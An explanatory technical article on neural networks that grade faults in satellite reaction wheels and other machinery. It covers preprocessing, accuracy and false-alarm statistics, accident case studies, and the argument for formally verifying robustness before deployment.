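# Neural networks that grade faults in safety-critical equipment, and the case for verifying their robustness before use

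## How a neural network grades faults in monitored equipment

In fault diagnosis, engineers infer a machine's condition from measurements taken while it runs. Sensors record vibration, speed, current, pressure or temperature as time series, which are sequences of readings in time order. Engineers long interpreted these signals with hand-written rules, such as a limit on a pump's vibration, but they increasingly train neural networks to do this. These programs learn from labelled examples how to assess the machine's condition from a stretch of signal.

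A neural network's fault grade matters most where a failure can end a mission, shut down a plant or hurt someone. Engineers disagree about what a developer should have to show before an operator relies on that grade. Some want a mathematical proof that small disturbances of the signal cannot change it. Others trust realistic tests and monitoring during service, or would rather restrict what the classifier may decide. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how these classifiers work, so this section examines one.

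### Detecting, naming and grading a fault

A monitoring system's simplest task is detection, which means reporting whether the machine is behaving normally. Naming the fault is harder, because the classifier has to pick the kind of fault, or fault class, such as bearing damage or loss of lubricant. Grading adds an urgency level, which indicates how soon the fault is likely to become a failure. A system can be very good at detection and still poor at grading, because moderate and severe cases of the same fault often resemble each other more than either resembles normal operation.

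Operators need the fault class because the remedy depends on it. From the summer of 2008, one of the reaction wheels (the spinning discs that turn a satellite) on XMM-Newton, the European Space Agency's X-ray telescope, occasionally drew more current than it should. Pantaleoni, Kirsch and colleagues (2013) report in *XMM-Newton's Reaction Wheels Re-lubrication Activities* that investigators traced the jumps to cage instability, a well-known bearing problem that only fresh lubricant can cure or mitigate. An alarm about abnormal current alone would not have given operators a reason to try lubricant. The wheel had an oil reservoir close to the bearing, so the operators could re-lubricate it in orbit. They did so twice in November 2012, but the instability came back both times. The same treatment cured a second wheel with the same symptoms, according to slides from ESA.

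The urgency level helps an operator decide when to act. *Severity Classification of Rotor Inter-Turn Short Circuits Using Eddy-Current Vibration Signals* (Rozhon, Bosson and colleagues, 2026) studies short circuits between the turns of a generator's rotor winding. It notes that a plant can watch a mild short circuit until the next scheduled outage, but an advanced one calls for immediate intervention. A yes-or-no detector raises the same alarm for both. Stopping a machine is also expensive. *Unsupervised Spatio-Temporal State Estimation for Fine-grained Adaptive Anomaly Diagnosis* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites losses of up to $20,000 for one minute of downtime at a car manufacturer. Modern plants also withstand many brief anomalies without failing. An operator who knows only that something is abnormal cannot weigh the fault against the cost of a stop, yet Sun and colleagues criticize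 detectors for industrial time series for rarely assessing severity.

KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the French technology group Thales have built a classifier that detects, names and grades faults in satellite reaction wheels. A reaction wheel is a flywheel with an electric motor. When the motor speeds the wheel up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other without using propellant. Full control requires at least three wheels, and satellites commonly carry four. The wheels spin almost constantly, which wears their bearings, and repair in orbit is rarely feasible. Wheel failures have compromised the Kepler, Dawn and SDO missions. The satellite maker Thales Alenia Space wants to add preventive monitoring to the fault-handling software already on board satellites, according to AI4Europe's *ULTIMATE* project page.

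*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that assigns urgency levels. It puts each wheel into one of thirteen states, either normal or one of four fault classes (A, B, C and D) at urgency level 1, 2 or 3. A higher level means the wheel is more likely to break down soon, so the ground station needs to know sooner. The developers keep the real names of the fault classes confidential, but they describe how each one affects the friction in the wheel.

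### From sensor readings to a histogram

The classifier grades one window of the time series at a time. In *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels*, a companion paper on the same project, Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues (2025) describe a window as lasting a few hours and containing around 80,000 readings. Each window has two channels, the wheel's spin rate ω and the friction torque f in its bearings. No sensor measures the friction directly. It is the difference between the torque the motor delivers, which is calculated from the motor current, and the torque that changes the wheel's speed, which is calculated from the wheel's acceleration.

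Everything that happens to the signal before it reaches a network goes by the name of preprocessing. In this classifier it starts from a simple physical model:

f = f_d · sign(ω) + f_v · ω + noise

The first term is dry friction, which comes from solid surfaces touching in the bearing. Its size, f_d, does not depend on speed, and sign(ω), which is +1 or −1, makes it oppose the rotation. The second term is viscous friction from the lubricant, which grows in proportion to speed, with coefficient f_v. On a plot of friction torque against spin rate, f_d is the intercept of the line and f_v is its slope, as Penacho Riveiros, Xing and colleagues (2024) explain for an earlier detector in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Categorization for Satellite Reaction Wheels*. Fault A raises the intercept, and Fault B raises the slope.

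For example, suppose f_d is 4 and f_v is 0.1. A wheel spinning at 20 radians per second then has a friction torque of 4 + 2 = 6 millinewton-metres. A class A fault that raises f_d to 5 adds 1 millinewton-metre at every speed. A class B fault that raises f_v to 0.15 also adds 1 millinewton-metre at 20 radians per second, but only 0.25 at 5 radians per second. If the wheel stayed at 20 radians per second throughout the window, no method could tell the two faults apart from these readings, so the spin rate has to vary to identify the fault class.

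Dry friction, however, jumps in healthy wheels as well as failing ones, for instance when oil collects in small pockets or when parts of the bearing shift. The software therefore has to find when the jumps occur (the changepoints) before it can estimate anything. It fits the friction model to a short segment of the window, moves the segment along and fits again. The fit is good as long as f_d is constant, so when it suddenly worsens, the segment must contain a jump, and the software cuts the window there. A longer segment gives better estimates, but it may include several jumps and, in a real-time detector, it delays the alarm.

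Between two changepoints f_d is constant, so ordinary linear regression can recover both coefficients for each interval. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues tested how much the jumps matter. With a single dry coefficient for the whole window, the model's average error on simulated friction was 0.13 beyond what noise explains, on a scale where normal friction is about 1. Letting f_d jump reduced this excess error to about 0.0025. They warn that a method that finds too many changepoints will also get a low error, because each extra changepoint makes the data easier to fit. Their windows contained about 26 changepoints on average.

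For faults A and B, the software then averages the estimates of f_d and f_v over all intervals. Faults C and D appear in the pattern of the jumps. A class C fault produces a rise in dry friction followed by a fall of roughly the same size, so the software looks for these pairs and records the size of each rise in a histogram for C. It puts the remaining jumps in a second histogram, for D. Each histogram divides the range of jump sizes into a fixed number of bins, M, and gives the share of jumps in each bin.

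Suppose the dry coefficient over six successive intervals is 1.0, 1.4, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2 (invented values again). The jumps are +0.4, −0.4, +0.2, +0.4 and −0.4. The two matching pairs each add 0.4 to the C histogram, and the leftover +0.2 goes to the D histogram. This preprocessing reduces some 80,000 pairs of readings to two averages and two short lists of shares, and no later network can recover the information it discards.

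### Thresholds, two small networks and the highest score

Each window goes through up to four grading modules in a fixed order, stopping as soon as one assigns a fault.

The first module compares the two averages with thresholds. A large enough rise in viscous friction means fault B, and the size of the rise determines the level. A very large rise in dry friction means A3. The milder grades A1 and A2 are left for later, since assigning them at this stage might misclassify windows with fault C or D, presumably because jumps also shift the average of f_d. Next, one neural network processes the C histogram, and then another processes the D histogram. Only windows in which neither network finds a fault reach the last module, which uses thresholds to separate A1, A2 and normal.

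Such a cascade outputs one result per window, so a wheel with two faults at once would get only the grade from whichever module reacts first. Each series in the data set has at most one fault, so the data do not test this case.

Both networks are tiny. They are feed-forward networks, meaning that numbers pass through them in one direction, from the input to the scores, without loops. Each has a single hidden layer of 10 units. Write h for the histogram. Every hidden unit j multiplies the bins by its own weights w_j, adds a constant b_j, and keeps the result only if it is positive:

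z_j = max(0, w_j · h + b_j), for j = 1, …, 10

Engineers call a unit of this kind a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer then forms one score for each possible grade from the ten values z:

y_c = v_c · z + a_c, for c = no C, C1, C2, C3

Training adjusts the weights and constants until the right grade tends to get the highest score on the labelled examples. A network of this shape has 10M + 54 weights and constants in total, or 254 if the histogram has 20 bins.

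The decision rule picks the grade with the highest score. Scores of 0.3, 2.1, 2.0 and −1.4 give C1, and so do scores of 0.3, 9.0, 2.0 and −1.4. The grade alone does not show that C2 scored almost as high as C1 in the first case. The deployed pipeline consists of the preprocessing, network and decision rule as they run in service.

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so ten units allow at most 1,024 on-off patterns. Within any one pattern, the scores are linear functions of the histogram. A computer can examine such a network exhaustively, which allowed Longuet and colleagues to run a verifier on both networks.

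In the companion paper, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues replaced the networks with support vector machines, which here compute a weighted sum of the bins and check its sign, and tested only whether each fault was present. They detected three of the four faults in about 95% of cases and the remaining one in all of them. Detection is easier than grading, so the figures are not directly comparable, but such good results from a single weighted sum suggest that preprocessing contributes more to the accuracy than the networks do. Preprocessing also causes some of the errors. In up to 14% of the windows with one kind of jump fault, the support vector machines reported the other kind, which the researchers attribute to jumps that an earlier step had assigned to the wrong source.

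### How often the grades are right

The labelled data include 2,000 normal series, 683 series for fault A, 871 for B, 792 for C and 875 for D. The series for each fault are divided equally among the urgency levels. The developers used 40% of the labelled data to set the thresholds and train the networks, and measured accuracy on a validation set.

All of these series come from a high-fidelity simulator at Thales Alenia Space, because real faulty data from satellites are scarce and the cause often remains uncertain even after a failure. In a simulator, the label is known because somebody set it. KTH's researchers did not know the model inside the simulator, so they could not simply design the classifier to mirror it. But the accuracy figures measure agreement with simulated wheels, and the urgency levels in the data come from the simulation. The figures therefore don't show how well the accuracy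 or the urgency levels would carry over to a wheel in orbit.

Two measures summarize the results. For any grade or group of grades X, sensitivity is the share of the series with X that the classifier finds, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the series graded X that really have it:

S(X) = (series correctly graded X) / (series that truly have X)

PPV(X) = (series correctly graded X) / (all series graded X)

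Low sensitivity means missed faults, and low PPV means false alarms. For detecting whether any fault is present, Longuet and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a PPV of 97.1%. For naming the fault class, sensitivity ranges from 98.0% for class A to 100% for classes C and D. The figures for urgency levels are lower, with a sensitivity of 92.8% for level 2 and a PPV of 86.6% for level 1, the only value reported below 90%.

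A confusion matrix shows where the errors go. It sets the true status of each series against the grade that the classifier gave. Read out by true status, the matrix that Longuet and colleagues publish looks like this:

| True status | Correct grade | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.1% | A1 0.9%, D1 0.6%, D2 0.2%, D3 0.2% |
| A1 | 92.1% | normal 6.7%, A2 1.1% |
| A2 | 95.6% | A1 3.1%, D1 1.3% |
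| A3 | 99.4% | A2 0.6% |
| B1 | 99.4% | normal 0.6% |
| B2 | 99.4% | B1 0.6% |
| B3 | 100% | none |
| C1 | 100% | none |
| C2 | 98% | C3 2% |
| C3 | 100% | none |
| D1 | 95.6% | D2 4.4% |
| D2 | 79.7% | D3 19.2%, D1 1.1% |
| D3 | 85.6% | D2 14.4% |

With the twelve fault grades weighted equally, about 84% of misgraded faulty series have the correct fault class but the wrong urgency level. The classifier grades about 13% as normal, nearly all of which are A1 series, and puts about 2% in the wrong fault class. Fault D accounts for most of the errors. The classifier grades 19.2% of D2 series as D3 and 14.4% of D3 series as D2. An operator who sees a D grade can be fairly sure of the fault class but should not rely too heavily on the level.

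It is somewhat reassuring that none of the level 3 faults were graded as normal and that no series was off by more than one level within its fault class. The 6.7% of A1 series graded as normal are false negatives, though of the mildest kind. An earlier summary of the project, *Anomaly Detection for Reaction Wheel Assemblies in Satellites* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025), similarly reports a sensitivity of 95 to 99% for most faults and around 85% for the hardest ones. The algorithm met 14 of its 16 performance targets and missed the other two by 3%.

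PPV is harder to interpret than sensitivity because it depends on how common faults are in the data. At these error rates, PPV would be near 97% only if well over a third of the labelled series named above were faulty, and in orbit nearly every window is normal. Suppose one window in a thousand contains a fault and the error rates stay the same. Of 100,000 windows, 100 are faulty, and the classifier flags nearly all of them. But it also flags 1.9% of the 99,900 normal ones, or about 1,900 false positives, so only about one alarm in twenty is real. Accuracy, the share of all windows graded correctly, does not reveal this problem. In *Hera AI FDIR*, slides on fault detection aboard the European asteroid probe Hera, Malek (2025) attributes one detector's high accuracy to normal samples heavily outnumbering anomalous ones.

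### What it means for a grade to be locally robust

A validation set measures how well the classifier grades the series in that set. Readings in service will differ, if only because sensors are noisy and drop data, and a classifier that grades a series correctly may grade a barely altered copy differently. Local robustness concerns whether such small changes to a given series can change its grade.

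Take a series s and collect all the altered versions of it that one cares about, such as every version in which no reading has moved by more than a small amount ε. This collection is the perturbation set, P_ε(s). The classifier is locally robust at s if every signal in the set gets the same grade as s itself:

for every x in P_ε(s): Class(x) = Class(s)

A single x with a different grade refutes the claim and is called a counterexample. A larger ε allows stronger disturbances and makes the property harder to satisfy. The perturbation set can also be defined in other ways, for example as all versions of the input with a slow sensor drift or with a certain share of the readings missing. Some standards writers call this property stability.

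Local robustness does not depend on the true state of the wheel. A classifier that grades a D3 series and every altered version of it as D2 is locally robust there, but consistently wrong. The property is called "local" because it applies to one series at a time. Robustness on a thousand series is therefore a thousand separate claims, none of which covers a new series outside all of the perturbation sets.

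The property concerns only the network if x is a histogram, but it concerns the whole deployed pipeline if x is the raw sequence of spin rates and friction torques. In that pipeline, preprocessing can magnify a small disturbance, since a little extra noise may be enough to create or hide a changepoint. In a window with about 26 jumps, one more jump can change a bin's share by almost four percentage points, and by more when the jumps are divided between two histograms.

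### Bearings, generators, valves and other machines

The reaction-wheel networks are unusually small for the field, and their input is heavily preprocessed. Networks for rolling bearings tend to be larger and take less processed signals. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) feed short pieces of raw vibration signal into a network with about 411,000 adjustable numbers. One window in their tests on data from Paderborn covers 16 milliseconds of signal, while the reaction-wheel classifier uses windows that cover hours.

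The researchers compared most of the network types now in use. A convolutional network slides small learned filters along the signal, and a ResNet is a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. An LSTM processes the signal in order and keeps a memory of what came before. A Transformer weighs each part of the signal against all the others. Mamba, a more recent design, carries a running summary along the signal, so its computation grows only in proportion to the signal's length. The choice of network made little difference. On the Paderborn data, accuracy under identical training ranged from 97.35% for the simple convolutional network to 98.68% for the researchers' own Mamba variant. On a second dataset, with three shaft speeds, all accuracies were between 98.94% and 99.47%. Other groups have built Mamba networks for bearings in aircraft engines.

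The remaining errors are more informative than the averages. On a widely used set from Case Western Reserve University, whose classes combine the damaged part with the diameter of the damage, the network of Chen and colleagues got 5 of 2,367 test windows wrong. In four of the five, it identified the right part but the wrong diameter, the same kind of error as with faults D2 and D3. On the Paderborn set, whose classes have no severity grades, the network mostly confused inner-ring damage with normal operation, classifying 178 damaged windows as normal and 193 normal ones as damaged. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bearing with mild inner-ring damage may resemble a healthy one, much as A1 resembles a normal wheel.

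Adjacent fault grades are also hard to tell apart in generators. Rozhon and colleagues built a laboratory generator whose rotor winding they could partly short-circuit through resistors of 100, 10 or 1 ohm, to represent mild, moderate and severe faults. They took 360 measurements with a displacement sensor near the shaft and a current probe, and reduced each to 18 features. Their classifier, XGBoost, is an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network, but it assigns grades in the same way. It was right 90.56% of the time. Sensitivity was 99% for the healthy state, 87% for mild faults, 84% for moderate ones and 94% for severe ones, and most mistakes were between adjacent grades. The moderate grade probably fared worst because it has a neighbour on either side, like D2, which fared worst among the levels of fault D.

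None of these classifiers is designed to account for the order of the grades. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalizes a network for giving the true class a low probability, regardless of which wrong classes get the rest. It therefore penalizes mistaking a severe fault for a moderate one as much as mistaking it for normal operation. In *Deep Hierarchical Knowledge Loss for Fault Intensity Diagnosis*, Sha, Gou and colleagues (2026) try to change that for cavitation, the formation and collapse of vapour bubbles in a flowing liquid. Working with the valve maker SAMSON, they sort sound recordings from pipe systems into no cavitation, incipient cavitation, constant cavitation and choked flow.

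Sha and colleagues arrange the classes in a tree, with "cavitation" as the parent of the three intensities, and have the network score every node. The training objective penalizes the network for scoring an intensity higher than its parent, since incipient cavitation is itself cavitation. Another term pushes apart the internal representations of different classes, by a margin that grows with their distance in the tree. To grade a recording, the software sums the scores along each path from the root to a final class and picks the path with the highest total. The method works with both convolutional networks and Transformers, and on four industrial data sets it outperformed the earlier methods they compared it with. The tree separates cavitation from its absence but does not rank the three intensities.

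Researchers keep adding variants. *Padé Approximant Neural Networks for Enhanced Electric Motor Fault Diagnosis* (2025) applies one to both sound and vibration from electric motors. Faults in reaction wheels can also be detected without learning each one from examples. *Satellite reaction wheels fault detection based on normalized conformal prediction intervals* (2026), by a group at the Spanish research centre Tecnalia and the University of Deusto, describes a method that takes the expected normal friction as a baseline and raises an alarm when the measurements depart from it, across 12 types of anomaly. One of its models is a multilayer perceptron, the same basic kind of network as those for faults C and D.

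Studies define severity differently, so comparing their results is risky. The reaction-wheel levels represent the likelihood of an early breakdown. In the generator experiment, severity is the value of a resistor, and in the Case Western data it is the diameter of the damage. Sun and colleagues assume that severity is proportional to the number of affected devices and to how long the anomaly lasts. A large defect is often urgent, but a classifier that measures a defect correctly has not predicted when the machine will fail. Someone still has to work out how the size of a defect relates to the time of failure, using physics or the maintenance records of similar machines.

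## What a wrong grade costs

A wrong grade causes harm when an operator relies on it, and each type of error leads the operator to a different mistake. The classifier can label a fault as normal (a false negative) or normal operation as a fault (a false positive). It can also detect a real fault but assign it the wrong class or urgency level.

### From the grade to the machine

After a false negative, a satellite's ground station receives no warning, and the wheel keeps running on a worn bearing until friction overwhelms the motor. Losing one wheel out of four uses up the spare, and losing a second can end a mission. NASA's Kepler telescope lost one wheel in 2012 and another in 2013, and could then no longer point steadily enough for its original search for planets. A warning doesn't always save a wheel. On XMM-Newton, the problem returned after re-lubrication. The harm from a missed fault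 therefore depends on what operators could have done about it.

False positives take up ground staff's time, so Longuet and colleagues want few of them, though their priority is avoiding false negatives. If the staff believe a false alarm, they may rest a healthy wheel and load the other three more heavily, or use up lubricant they will need later. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues point out that some real changes in friction do not lead to failure, so even a correct report of a change may require no action.

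If the network assigns the wrong fault class, the operator knows that something is wrong but applies the wrong remedy. For example, adding oil will not repair a damaged bearing surface, so the fault continues while the operator believes it is fixed.

A wrong urgency level changes when staff deal with the wheel. The expected loss from under-grading is roughly the probability that the wheel fails during the extra delay, multiplied by the loss that failure would cause. A day's delay matters little if the wheel has a month left, but a great deal if it has two days. Longuet and colleagues give no time scale for their levels, so no one can calculate the expected loss from the 14.4% of D3 series graded as D2. Over-grading makes staff hurry unnecessarily, and if it happens often enough, they may stop hurrying for level 3.

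### Why most alarms in service can be false

The estimate that only about one reaction-wheel alarm in twenty would be real follows from a general formula. Let π be the share of windows with a fault, S the sensitivity, and F the false positive rate, which is the share of normal windows that the classifier flags. The positive predictive value is then

PPV = Sπ / (Sπ + F(1 − π))

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the ratio of faulty to normal windows. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by S/F. For the reaction-wheel classifier, S is 99.6% and F is 1.9%, so the multiplier is about 52.

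The labelled data contain 3,221 faulty series and 2,000 normal ones, so the odds of a fault are 1.61 to 1. An alarm multiplies those odds by about 52, raising them to about 84 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. (The published PPV is slightly lower, at 97.1%, which suggests that the validation set had a larger share of normal series.) If one window in 1,000 is faulty, the same alarm raises the odds to only 52 to 999, or a probability of about 5%.

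| Share of windows with a fault | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 62% (the labelled data) | 98.8% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |

With four wheels and four-hour windows, a satellite produces 24 windows a day, so it raises a false alarm about every two days. One team could handle that, but an operator of a hundred such satellites would get about 46 false alarms a day.

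If one window in 1,000 contains a fault, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. A rate that low is hard to measure, since 2,000 normal series would yield only two false positives on average. A simpler remedy is to wait for two flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm. If errors in successive windows were independent, this would cut the false positive rate to 0.036%, and about 73% of alarms would be real. But they probably aren't independent, because a healthy wheel with unusual friction will look unusual in the next window too. Waiting also delays every genuine alarm by a few hours.

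Some grades deserve more trust than others. If faults occur in one window in 1,000 and are spread evenly over the twelve fault grades, only about 3.4% of D3 alarms would come from a wheel with a D3 fault, because the classifier also grades 0.2% of normal series as D3. It graded none of the 2,000 normal series as B3, so a B3 alarm looks far more credible. But that result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%, which would still make most B3 alarms false.

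### Grading by expected cost

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth raising. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and missing an urgent fault costs 50, and let p be the probability that the fault is present. Silence then costs 50p on average, while an alarm costs 1 − p. The alarm is cheaper when

50p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/51, or about 2%

If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, an alarm is worth raising when the probability of a real fault exceeds 1/(k + 1). When a miss costs about 50 times as much, that threshold is about 2%, so alarms that are real 5% of the time are worth raising. If a miss cost only ten times as much, the threshold would be about 9% and the same alarms would not be worth raising.

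Plain accuracy hides all this. Take 100,000 windows, 100 of them with an urgent fault, and compare the classifier with a program that always reports "normal". The program is right 99.9% of the time and misses every fault, at a cost of 5,000 units. The classifier is right only 98.1% of the time, but its roughly 1,900 false alarms and its occasional miss cost about 1,920 units. Accuracy favours the useless program. The classifier is the better choice whenever a miss costs more than about 19 false alarms. (This counts each window separately. A persistent fault gives the classifier several chances, so a single missed window usually costs less than a missed fault.)

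With several grades, the developer needs a cost C(g, t) for giving grade g when the true status is t. The best grade is the one with the lowest expected cost:

choose the g that minimizes Σ_t p(t) · C(g, t)

Picking the most probable grade minimizes expected cost when all errors cost the same, but may not when some cost more. For fault D, suppose D1, D2 and D3 are equally common, and under-grading by one level costs k times as much as over-grading by one level. If the operator treated every D2 grade as D3, the 14.4% of D3 series now graded as D2 would get the right level. But the 79.7% of D2 series now graded correctly would be over-graded by one level, and the 4.4% of D1 series now graded as D2 would be over-graded by two levels instead of one. The change would lower the expected cost once k exceeds about 6, so at a ratio of 50 the operator should treat every D2 grade as D3.

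All this depends on p being a real probability. Developers usually convert a network's scores into numbers that add up to 1, but these can be badly calibrated, meaning that faults given a probability of 2% do not occur 2% of the time. The numbers also reflect the mix of faults in the training data. If half of the training windows were faulty and the network gives a fault a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. If only one window in 1,000 is faulty in service, the developer has to divide those odds by 999, which lowers the probability to 0.9%, below the 2% threshold.

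### Training with unequal costs

Developers can also build the costs into training. In cost-weighted training, they multiply the penalty for each example by the cost of getting it wrong, so that an urgent fault counts 50 times as much as a normal window. The network then learns as if urgent faults were 50 times as common. Where it would have reported a probability p, it ideally reports

q = 50p / (50p + 1 − p)

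This exceeds one half exactly when p exceeds 1/51, so picking the grade with the higher score now minimises the expected cost. However, q is no longer the probability of a fault, and an operator who reads it as one will be alarmed too often. A few heavily weighted examples can also dominate training. If the costs change, the developer has to retrain the network or undo the weighting, whereas a threshold applied afterwards is easy to change.

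Ordinal training uses the order of the levels. It penalizes an error by how many levels it is off, for example with the loss

L = Σ_g p(g) · |g − t|

where t is the true level, g runs over all levels and normal counts as level 0. Suppose a network gives normal 40%, level 1 5%, level 2 20% and level 3 35%. Normal is the most probable status, but choosing it would be wrong by 1.5 levels on average. Level 2 would be wrong by only 1.2, so it is the better choice if the cost grows with the distance.

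That loss treats under-grading and over-grading alike. If the loss for each level of under-grading is instead k times the loss for each level of over-grading, the grade with the lowest expected loss is the highest level g for which the probability that the true level is g or higher exceeds 1/(k + 1). In the example, k = 50 gives level 3.

For the reaction wheels, whether a grade is too high or too low probably matters more than how far off it is. No published error within a fault class is off by more than one level, so a symmetric ordinal loss would have few large errors to remove. It also can't rank mistakes between fault classes, because the classes have no natural order, so someone has to fill in those entries of the cost table by hand.

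### A hot bearing at East Palestine

Investigators of the derailment at East Palestine, the crash of the helicopter G-REDL and the fire at the Toledo refinery all found warnings that did not lead to the right action. Fixed limits and people did the grading in these cases, without neural networks. A classifier could take over part of that work, but the response to its grades would still depend on displays, procedures and tired people.

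On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Railroads look for such bearings with trackside detectors that measure each bearing's temperature as it passes. Over the last 30 miles, three detectors measured the failing bearing at 38, 103 and 253 degrees Fahrenheit above the air temperature. Only the third reading exceeded the railroad's limit for stopping a train, which was 170 degrees, and the train derailed before the crew could stop it.

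The second reading, at Salem, amounted to under-grading, because the detector measured a real rise but the limit classed it as harmless. Fortune (2024) reports that railroads had developed the detectors without guidance on where to place them or when they should trigger an alarm. After the accident, the six biggest railroads promised to install them an average of 15 miles apart and to stop trains at 170 degrees. It seems neither measure would have prevented this derailment, because Norfolk Southern already used that limit and the gaps between the three detectors, 10 and 20 miles, already averaged 15.

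A rule based on the temperature trend might have done better. The bearing had warmed by 65 degrees in the 10 miles before Salem, and at that rate it would have passed 170 degrees about halfway to the next detector. Whether such a rule is worth having depends on how often healthy bearings warm that much between detectors, because each time one did, the rule would stop a train unnecessarily.

### A metal particle in a helicopter gearbox

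On 1 April 2009, the main rotor of a Super Puma helicopter, G-REDL, separated in flight over the North Sea after a cracked gear destroyed the gearbox. All 16 people on board died, according to FlightGlobal. The operator monitored the gearbox with a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which records vibration and logs a warning when a magnetic detector catches a metal chip in the oil.

Eight days before the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL crashed, its health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) recorded 667 warnings of metal chips in one day. Nobody investigated them because the computer on the ground displayed no alert, according to the *Report on the Accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The computer displays no alerts if the helicopter's data card has not closed down correctly. The engineers therefore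 got a false negative even though the detector had worked.

Alerts did appear the next day, and an engineer found a particle just under 3 millimetres long on the detector. The operator planned to replace the gearbox. According to the AAIB's *Air Accident Report* (2011), the engineer did not think the particle unusual, because staff had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and such work sometimes leaves particles behind. The manufacturer's specialists, advising by telephone and email, believed that the particles came from a different part of the gearbox and recommended a generic procedure for identifying debris. Using this procedure, the engineers mistook the particle, which had come from the gear that later failed, for silver or cadmium plating. The procedure described such plating as "unimportant", and the operator cancelled the replacement.

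Misclassifying the debris led to the wrong urgency, but the right class might not have been enough to prevent the crash, since the same procedure allowed a gearbox with a small amount of steel debris to return to service under close monitoring for 25 flying hours. The operator checked the detectors regularly anyway, and found nothing more in the 36 flying hours before the crash. Those clean checks were weak evidence that the gearbox was sound, because a ring of magnets inside it caught debris before it could reach some of the detectors. The engineers did not carry out the task of opening that part of the gearbox to examine the magnets.

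HUMS also raised a false alarm. The engineers had first telephoned the manufacturer about an abnormal vibration trend on a different gear, but the trend turned out to be an anomaly in the ground computer. In the last minutes of the flight, HUMS recorded new chip warnings, but that type of helicopter could not show them to the crew. Two and a half seconds before the first cockpit warning, the co-pilot reported by radio that the aircraft was serviceable.

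### The alarm flood at Toledo

Operators can also miss an alarm that is correct and has the right priority. Engineers call it an alarm flood when an operator receives more alarms than one person can handle, and they commonly put the limit at ten in ten minutes. On 20 September 2022, operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced a flood for nearly 12 hours. In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) counted 3,712 alarms.

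That evening, liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, overflowed into a drum that should have held fuel gas. At 6:10 p.m. the drum's high-level alarm appeared in the colour for high priority. Over the next seven minutes 55 alarms came in, and at 6:17 a control-room operator radioed colleagues outside. They began to drain the drum by hand, as they often did, while the valve feeding naphtha towards it stayed open. Naphtha escaped to the ground, and at 6:46 the vapour caught fire and killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* puts the damage at about $597 million.

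The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms delayed the operators and distracted them from finding the source of the liquid. In a similar overflow in 2019, operators closed the valve before naphtha reached the furnaces. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also lists an excessive number of alarms among the failings in a 1994 accident.

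Expected-cost grading usually assigns a fixed cost to each false alarm, but the actual harm varies. One extra alarm on a quiet day wastes a few minutes, while during an alarm flood it can hide the alarm that matters. In a flood, a true but redundant alarm does the same harm as a false one. Lowering a classifier's threshold to 2% to avoid missing faults may therefore cause people to miss real alarms among the extra ones.

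Averages also hide floods. Under the industry standard ISA 18.2, an alarm system should spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. The CSB points out that 1% of a month is about seven hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator faced all seven in a single shift. The Toledo console met the standard's targets in most months of 2022. According to the CSB, the refinery now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

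## The case for proving robustness before deployment

Weighing the consequences of errors helps an operator only if the grade depends on the state of the machine. If a little sensor noise can turn a D3 grade into a D2, the operator may neglect a failing wheel, however carefully the developers set the thresholds. Some engineers therefore want a mathematical proof of local robustness before a classifier enters service. They include the Thales team behind the reaction-wheel study, research groups working on the Marabou verifier, and researchers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

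### Why they do not rely on tests alone

Longuet and colleagues treat extremely high reliability as a condition for putting the classifier on board, because nobody can replace a bearing in orbit. In *Towards safe and reliable Neural Networks controllers*, Fernandez Adiego (2024) notes that a misbehaving network at a particle accelerator could cause long downtime, damage expensive equipment and even endanger staff. CERN already uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, on the programs that control and protect its industrial plant. Its engineers would like to hold neural networks to the same standard.

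Research on fragile networks began with deliberate attacks, but Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that sensor noise, environmental disturbances and modelling inaccuracies can also produce the small input changes that disrupt a network's output. A classifier in service will encounter such changes constantly.

Tests can cover only a few of the inputs a network could receive. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) notes that a finite training set leaves out rare corner cases. The same is true of a test set. Suppose a network takes 20 numbers as input, and an engineer tests every combination of their lowest and highest possible values. That takes 2²⁰ tests, about a million, and none covers the values in between. For a reaction-wheel window with 160,000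 numbers, the count of combinations would have more than 48,000 digits. A proof covers all of these inputs at once, including the infinitely many in between.

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) argue for verifying an industrial network that looks for wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. They are verifying it with the defence company Elbit Systems. A missed fire could kill people, and they cite earlier findings that even highly accurate networks can fail badly after a small change to the input. They also want to prove that the network's confidence never drops when the fire signal gets stronger, because trained networks can violate even this seemingly obvious property.

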